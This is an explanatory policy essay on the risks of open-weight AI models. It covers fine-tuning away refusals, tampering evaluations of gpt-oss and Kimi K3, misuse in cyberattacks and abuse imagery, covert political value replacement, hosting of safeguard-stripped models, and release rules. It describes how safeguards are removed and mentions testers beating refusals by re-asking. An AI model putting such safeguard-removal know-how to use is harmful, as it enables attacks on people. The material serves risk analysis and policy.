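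The researchers first used reward training to bring the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained the model further in biology, with specialist data and access to a web browser. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training, it scored higher than the experts, who scored about 20%. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

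To estimate marginal risk, Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on protocols, and clearly ahead of all three Chinese models only on new troubleshooting questions. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1.

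Cybersecurity training improved gpt-oss very little. The researchers trained it on 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions, but its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version beat o3. None of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Training away refusals could not help because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management.

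OpenAI calls its threshold for concern High capability. To reach it in biology, a model must give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered, and they say this finding contributed to the decision to release it.

The comparison was not quite even because OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm. Those models' worst cases were probably worse than the tests suggested, so gpt-oss probably added even less risk. But OpenAI used fairly small training sets and simple software, and a real attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product. The study covered dangerous capabilities and did not consider what would happen if someone gave gpt-oss different values.

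### A series of small increases

If each developer compares its model with the latest rival, the total risk can keep rising even though no single release looks reckless. Suppose developers accept any model that scores no more than three points above the best existing open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each release becomes the baseline for the next, so ten releases in a row could each gain three points and pass, leaving open models 30 points higher.

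Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They say developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could make open models dangerous even if no single release adds much risk.

An absolute limit stops this drift only if it stays fixed, which is hard to ensure. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as "meaningful counterfactual uplift" to novices, meaning help beyond what they could get otherwise. If that comparison includes the open models available at the time, the limit rises as those models improve. To stay fixed, the definition would have to compare against the tools available on a particular date.

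There is still a good argument for the marginal approach. A developer who withholds a model that is no better than those already available prevents almost no harm and gives up the benefits of releasing it. This argument holds for a single developer at a single moment, but not when several developers each make the same calculation and together raise the level of risk.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm will follow, because people go on to fine-tune the model. It recommends setting explicit triggers for further evaluation, and reserves the most intensive testing for releases more capable than the best closed models. The best open models usually trail the closed ones, so this testing would seldom be required. Even a model more dangerous than any earlier open-weight release could be exempt if it were less capable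 than the best closed models.

### Kimi K3 and the shrinking lead of closed models

Later tests of hacking ability show how quickly a baseline can change. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. They found it significantly weaker than the best closed models but stronger than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks a month earlier (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

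On a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choice. The most capable models achieved this in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

The institutes also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 completed 11 steps on average, Kimi K3 17, and the leading American models 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms,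 so a real network with competent staff would be harder to attack. A year earlier, every model in OpenAI's gpt-oss study had failed the simulated network tests when given no hints. The two sets of tests were different, but models have clearly become better at this kind of attack.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. AISI, the British institute, reports a similar experience with two other open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame this by asking again a few times. Because these models rarely refuse, removing their refusals adds little to the risk of cyberattacks. Most of the added risk comes from releasing models that are capable of cyberattacks, and it would remain even if refusals were impossible to remove.

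The lead that closed models have over open-weight models matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. By this measure, releasing the weights of a model like GLM-5.2 lets people use an ability without supervision about half a year after they could first use it under supervision.

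The low cost of running open-weight models adds to the risk, and scores don't capture this. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far than the others, but an attacker who doesn't mind failing can afford to run it many times against many targets.

These results weaken Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgment that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. The researchers said their judgment assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, and that assumption now looks less likely to hold. The results don't directly overturn the judgment, because the new tests mostly measure exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

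### Attacks that use open models

Criminals use open-weight models. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November 2026 of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were running tools designed to test an organisation's security with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent of these tools, which was reportedly also used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

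The NCSC had earlier forecast that most threat groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models, and had judged that releasing capable open models probably makes it easier to build such tools. The agency now says the tools have made attackers faster, more thorough and cheaper to run. But it found that attackers exploited no new weaknesses, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

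This is evidence of marginal risk from speed and scale, but it is weaker evidence about altered models. In its description, the NCSC doesn't distinguish attacks that used open models from those that used stolen access to closed ones, or suggest that the attackers had fine-tuned anything. The attackers may not have needed to, since recent open models rarely refuse such work.

Lawfare reports that open-weight models speed up the work of skilled attackers and researchers looking for flaws, but that nobody can simply ask one to run an entire attack campaign. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified open-weight text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, though the existence of these models doesn't show how much damage they have done.

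### Altered image models and abuse material

The clearest harm from altered open-weight models is synthetic child sexual abuse material. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for creating it.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed, recorded 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. The charity also cautions that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so part of the increase may reflect better detection. Its count of still images has also grown, to 6,310 in the first half of 2026 from 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI-Generated Child Sexual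 Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that people can fine-tune these models on photographs of real abuse, which harms the children in them again. Besides removing refusals, this fine-tuning can teach a model to produce a particular kind of image or the likeness of a particular person.

Kapoor and colleagues' steps help explain why the added risk is so much larger for images than for most text. The image is itself the harm, so the person who makes it needs no laboratory, accomplice or further skill. Older tools required more time and expertise. Existing defences mainly remove images from the platforms that host them, which does little to stop people sharing them through private channels. New technical safeguards would come too late for models that people have already downloaded.

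This evidence supports the claim that altered open-weight models do serious harm. But it comes from image generators, which have no values to replace, so it doesn't show that replacing a language model's values does serious harm.

### Little evidence of harm from changed values

There is very little documented harm from language models that someone has retrained with political or extremist values. Casper and colleagues' list of harmful uses of modified open-weight models includes abuse images, models tuned for malicious tasks and models without safeguards, but no political case. Kapoor and colleagues found disinformation among the seven kinds of misuse that earlier writers had discussed, but that means using a model to produce false content, which an ordinary model may also do with a suitable prompt. Perplexity's version of DeepSeek-R1 is a prominent example of an outsider changing a model's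 political answers and releasing the result, and many people regard it as an improvement.

Harm of this kind would also be hard to detect. A hacked company usually finds out eventually, and an analyst can recognise an abuse image, but someone who has used a slanted assistant for six months may never learn that it was slanted. It would also be hard to tell how much the assistant had changed their opinions. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none, but it makes any estimate of the damage a guess. The laboratory results on political fine-tuning can't fill this gap because they measured what models wrote, not how it affected readers.

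A small slant in a widely used assistant could affect more people than an openly extremist model that only extremists download. In this respect, the experiments with respectable-looking economics answers are more worrying than those that produced villainous models.

### Closed models and prompts as alternatives

People also misuse closed models, which lowers the marginal risk of open ones. Lawfare describes a single hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) cites the revelation in September 2026 that people had used Claude, which is also closed, in ways that could support work on biological weapons. People can also misuse closed models through the illegal resellers in the NCSC's warning.

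Treating closed release as perfectly safe therefore overstates the risk that open release adds. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about the safeguards on hosted models, citing how Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's own service. In the case of the 14 companies, researchers studied the attacks using a copy of the hacker's working files from a compromised machine, so such misuse can be discovered without a provider's monitoring, which may not be reliable.

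A company that runs a closed model can respond when it learns of misuse, but existing copies of an open-weight model stay as they are. The two kinds of release may therefore be similarly risky in the first week but differ greatly after two years, when thousands of people have had time to experiment with the open model.

The other alternative is prompting, because someone who wants a partisan assistant doesn't need to fine-tune a model if an instruction can slant it. Graham and colleagues found that prompting rivalled fine-tuning for left-leaning views but not for right-leaning ones. For a movement that runs its own chatbot, a prompt may be good enough, and fine-tuning would then add little.

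This objection is stronger against fine-tuning than against open weights, since nobody can check the instructions given to a private copy. Fine-tuning also puts the slant into the weights, which a prompt can't do, so anyone who copies the altered model gets the slant too. A business could build a customer-service assistant on such a copy without knowing to check for it.

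## Release choices for developers, hosting sites and governments

People who favour open release and people who want to limit it mostly agree that anyone can retrain an open-weight model cheaply. They disagree about whether this is mainly a danger or a benefit, and about what to do while nobody knows how large the danger is.

### The case for open release

Much of what researchers know about retraining comes from open weights. To find the direction that controls refusal, Arditi and colleagues had to read and alter the internal activity of 13 models, which is impossible through a chat window. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists other benefits. Outsiders can check a company's claims against the model itself, and defenders can rehearse attacks with the tools a real attacker would use. An organisation can keep sensitive data on its own premises, and speakers of a language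 with few written texts can adapt a model for themselves. One of the framework's two developers, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models and so has an interest in promoting them, but Casper and colleagues, who write mainly about the risks, name similar benefits.

Open weights also give more people power over what models are like. The developer of a closed model can change its values overnight for all its users, who may not notice. Nobody can do that to a copy of an open model on someone's own machine. Developers can't recall released weights, which is usually an argument against releasing them, but it also protects users from such changes.

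Eric Hartford, a programmer who had fine-tuned open-weight models to stop refusing requests, defended such models in a blog post in May 2023. He objected that popular models carried an American outlook, and argued that every political, religious or cultural group should be able to have its own model. He thought refusals interfered with legitimate uses such as fiction, and that a program on someone's computer should do what its owner asks. He also argued that people who want to add their own values need to start from a model without the developer's.

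Hartford's last claim, that removing refusals is a necessary first step, has not held up well. Perplexity and Graham's team changed the political answers of models that their developers had already aligned. The rest of Hartford's argument is about freedom, and experiments can't refute it.

The developer of one tool for removing refusals gave a narrower defence, telling Stokel-Walker (2026) that the resulting model was simply "an answering machine" (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Fafuła's experiment suggests that removing refusals can affect more than whether a model answers, since the altered models also became more optimistic about share prices.

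### The case for limits

A developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Waiting therefore keeps both choices available, which is valuable while the harm is uncertain. Suppose there is a probability p that a model will turn out to be dangerous, and that releasing it now would then do harm H. A few months' delay would reveal the danger in time to prevent that harm, but would sacrifice benefits worth B. On average, waiting is better if

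p · H > B

If p is 1%, waiting is justified only if the harm, H, is more than a hundred times as large as the lost benefits. The case for waiting is weaker if the developer would learn little from the delay. It is also weaker if a rival is about to release an equally capable model, because H includes only the harm that waiting would prevent.

Open release also makes problems harder to discover. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reports that open-weight models run on users' own computers and don't need the internet, so developers can't see what people ask them. By contrast, a company that hosts a model could, in principle, notice that a customer had trained a political slant into it.

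### Which premises the two sides dispute

The worry that outsiders can easily replace a model's values rests on five premises. Defenders of open release mainly dispute the last, that altered models add real harm. They have little reason to dispute the first three, which concern how easily outsiders can reshape a model. Hartford's hope that every group could have its own model depends on easy retraining. Some defenders also hope that better tamper resistance will eventually make the fourth premise false.

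People who want limits can accept all five premises but dispute the other side's assumption that society can wait for evidence of harm and then respond. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives the example of break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, which nobody can take back. This example is evidence of harm from a capable open model, but it isn't evidence about models whose values have been changed.

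The risks of someone removing a model's refusals and of someone replacing its values may call for different release decisions. An unusually capable model can be worth delaying because of what it could do without refusals. Value replacement gives little reason to delay any particular release, since a propagandist can use older models almost as well.

### Tampering tests before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can retrain it as an attacker would and publish the results. Casper and colleagues looked for such tests in the documentation of ten popular families of open-weight language models from 2025, one from each of the organisations with the most downloads. Only OpenAI reported any, in its study of gpt-oss. Six of the developers wrote at least briefly about selecting training data for safety, but none mentioned training for tamper resistance, staged release or ways of tracing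 copies. Some developers may have taken precautions that they didn't document.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026 by Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, treats tampering tests as necessary before release. Developers should measure the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights. They should also test changes other than fine-tuning, such as compressing the model, merging it with another or planting a trigger.

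Tampering tests show what the model can do without refusals, which helps a developer judge how dangerous removing them would be. However, the tests don't make refusals any harder to remove.

No developer seems to have run such a test for values. A developer could fine-tune its model on a few hundred slanted answers, as Graham and colleagues did, and measure how far the slant spreads. Their small Gemma model shifted much less than GPT-4.1, so results might differ between models. Passing would prove little, since another dataset might shift the model more, and a test that nearly every model failed would be useless as a condition of release. The test would be more useful for warning businesses that build on copies other people have altered.

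### Green, yellow and red zones

Under the framework, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do once altered, and how well society can withstand the harm. The risk is unacceptable when the first three together outweigh the fourth. The developer then puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Release the weights |
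| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting sites | Restrict the release or stage it |
| Red | Beyond a fixed limit, for example in helping with biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release |

Because refusals are so easy to remove, it makes sense for the green zone to require that altered versions of a model also be acceptable. For the same reason, an ability may be intolerable in an open model even if it would be tolerable in a hosted one.

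The framework is voluntary, however, and the four-part comparison is an overall judgement, with no separate test for each part. A company that wants to release a model has plenty of room to decide that society can absorb the risk.

The red limits include large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, so they could cover some models retrained to produce propaganda. But a model would have to be dangerously persuasive to reach that limit, so an assistant with an ordinary partisan slant probably would not reach it. The framework deals directly with refusal removal but hardly at all with value replacement.

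### Staged release and withholding

Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested it first, and then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic found GLM-5.3 could turn known browser flaws into working attacks in 12% of attempts. With its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. The House Homeland Security Committee says the model was about as capable of building attacks as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee estimates that the computing needed to remove the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. That is far more than the $2.50 reported for a 70-billion-parameter Llama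 3 model, but a criminal group could afford it.

The staged release gave defenders time to prepare, but the weights still became public in the end. Staging can delay the harm from removing a model's refusals, but it does little about replacing its values, because early testers won't find a slant that somebody adds after the final stage.

A developer could instead let people use a model without giving them all of it. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping part of the network on the developer's servers, tying the model to approved hardware, and encrypting it, though they see these mainly as steps towards a full release. While in place, such restrictions would make it harder both to remove the model's refusals and to replace its values. But a split model has to exchange data with the server for every token, which slows it down. The encryption method Casper and colleagues describe is practical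 only for models with tens of millions of weights, far smaller than the leading ones.

Withholding a model's weights prevents outsiders from removing its refusals or replacing its values, unless the developer offers a fine-tuning service. It also gives up the benefits of openness and has no effect on models that are already public. It is therefore most useful for keeping a new and dangerous ability from people who would remove the refusals. It does little to prevent value replacement overall, and the developer can still change its own model's values.

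### Altered models on Hugging Face

Once a model's weights are public, the sites that distribute altered copies have more influence over those copies than the original developer does. Stokel-Walker reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, was hosting more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed.

These labels are probably accurate. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories, or collections of model files, and tested 20 altered models on requests for things like election disinformation and instructions for crimes. Unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% of unsafe requests, and the altered ones with substantially more. These figures don't show how many people use the models.

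Hugging Face's rules depend largely on what a model is for. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a record of the site's policy as of May 2026, Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model that answers every question isn't necessarily designed for an attack, so it may be within the rules. Another clause recorded by ConductAtlas gives Hugging Face some discretion beyond its listed bans by allowing it to respond to new problems as the technology develops.

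In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. But the same creator's other altered models stayed up, as did models that other people advertised for the same purpose. Hugging Face, which the chipmaker Nvidia has bought, did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the others. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company had said it weighed the tensions in each context and worked to identify the highest-risk models. This approach allows exceptions but makes decisions hard to predict.

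Stricter removal of ready-made models with their safeguards stripped out would have some effect on misuse. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, says determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering finished models to everyone. The framework's developers similarly note that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for people who lack the skill to do so. Taking down these copies would therefore hinder casual users more than organised ones, but it would also deprive researchers of useful material. Arditi, whose work helped establish a common method of refusal removal, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about whether the site should allow such models.

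Hosting sites are less able to deal with value replacement than with refusal removal. People who remove a model's refusals usually say so because it attracts users, but a covert propagandist would not disclose the change. A site would have to test every upload on many questions and then decide which opinions to forbid.

Asking uploaders to declare which model they started from and how they changed it would be less intrusive and could help with both kinds of change. Sites could verify some of this, because researchers can often tell from the weights whether one model descends from another. But Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a whole site this way would take millions of comparisons, and current methods work poorly on models merged from several others. A business that knows which model a copy came from still wouldn't know how its opinions have changed, but it would at least know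 that it needs to test the copy and not rely on the original developer's results.

### US policy and the House report on Chinese models

In a July 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that there was too little evidence yet to justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favourable to open models. It left release decisions to developers, promised support for open models and called for leading American ones based on American values. Neither document restricted removing a model's refusals or replacing its values, although the monitoring the NTIA recommended could reveal growing harm from either.

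By November 2026, Congress was paying more attention to where open-weight models come from. Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They began the investigation in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Their 12 recommendations include an American initiative to develop open-weight models, an "AI bill of materials" that would record the components of an AI product, and a ban on using Chinese models for federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

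The chairmen treat a model's values as a security matter. They write that a company adopting a model also brings in the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of the people who trained it. They warn that others can rename the model and build it into products without disclosing its origin.

However, a ban based on origin would handle value replacement poorly. It would exclude a Chinese model even if an American company had corrected its political answers, and admit an American model even if somebody had retrained it on 200 slanted answers. Censorship returned in a compressed version of Perplexity's model, which supports a reply the chairmen could make, that correction isn't reliable. But that unreliability is also a reason to test the finished product, wherever it came from.

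A bill of materials would be more useful if it listed every later round of training as well as the original developer. Businesses could then see that someone had changed a model after its release, regardless of whether the change affected its refusals or its values. But people who alter models for crime or covert propaganda would ignore the requirement. The proposed American initiative would reduce dependence on Chinese developers, but it would also give people more models to alter.

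### China's rules on values and open models

China regulates model output more directly. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services for the public in mainland China to uphold core socialist values, the government's official set of principles. A company that offered Perplexity's version of DeepSeek-R1 to the Chinese public would probably break this rule. The measures thus restrict value replacement only when the new values conflict with the official ones and a company offers the service in China. They don't stop people abroad from retraining a Chinese model.

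China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has also issued guidance on open models. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the committee calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, explain the risks to people who download a model, and specify prohibited uses. This could discourage people from carelessly removing a model's refusals, but a list of prohibited uses doesn't prevent anyone from retraining a model to remove its refusals or change its values.

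The Chinese government has its own reasons to encourage open release. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee also says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. If it covered the weights, such a restriction could keep foreigners from making either change to those models, but it would not affect copies they already have.

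### The European Union's one-third line

The EU's AI Act places obligations on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. Open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary documentation rules unless they pose systemic risk.

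Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, and it will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

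Someone who retrains another company's model takes on a provider's obligations only in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative line at one third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 100 examples of 500 tokens each, going through them five times. At about six operations per weight for each token, the total is

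100 × 500 × 5 = 250,000 tokens

6 × 70 billion × 250,000 ≈ 10¹⁷ operations

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly 32 million times what the fine-tuning uses. The modifier would need more than three billion examples of the same length to reach it.

A larger model wouldn't change this much. Both the original training and the modification take computation in proportion to the number of weights, so the weights cancel out:

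modification ÷ original training ≈ tokens in the modification ÷ tokens in the original training

To reach the threshold, a modifier in effect has to process a third as much text as the original developer did. The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model so that it would treat large and small models equally. But this means it also measures how much data someone uses, and a few hundred examples will never come close to reaching it.

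If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Even Perplexity's much larger retraining of DeepSeek-R1 probably fell below the lower threshold. If its 40,000 prompts had answers of 2,000 tokens each, one training pass through them, counting all 671 billion weights, would take about 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about a hundredth of that threshold.

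The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach its threshold, and says the rule is meant mainly for the future. An advantage of the high threshold is that a firm can teach a model about its products without taking on a developer's obligations. The Commission reasonably expects a modification that large to change the model significantly, but the few-example studies show that a much smaller one can too.

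The guidelines' underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a highly capable model's refusals could change its systemic risk with very little computation. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the European Commission promises to consider individual cases, so it could in principle treat whoever removed the refusals as a provider. But its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original computation. A change in political values is even less likely to make the modifier a provider. It need not affect generality or capabilities, and it would create systemic risk only if it threatened society on a large scale.

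EU law can do more about refusal removal through the original developer. One reason the European Commission gives for its threshold is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk. By the same reasoning, the developer can foresee some smaller modifications, and refusal removal is among the most predictable. The developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk should therefore have to consider refusal removal when assessing the model's risks, which would be hard to do without tampering tests.

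The same duty would cover value replacement only if the change could create a systemic risk, such as large-scale manipulation. A party or company that slants a small open-weight model without disclosing it would usually fall outside these rules. A duty to disclose such retraining when offering a model to the public would address the deception while still letting people choose a model's values. However, regulators would still struggle to find those who didn't comply.
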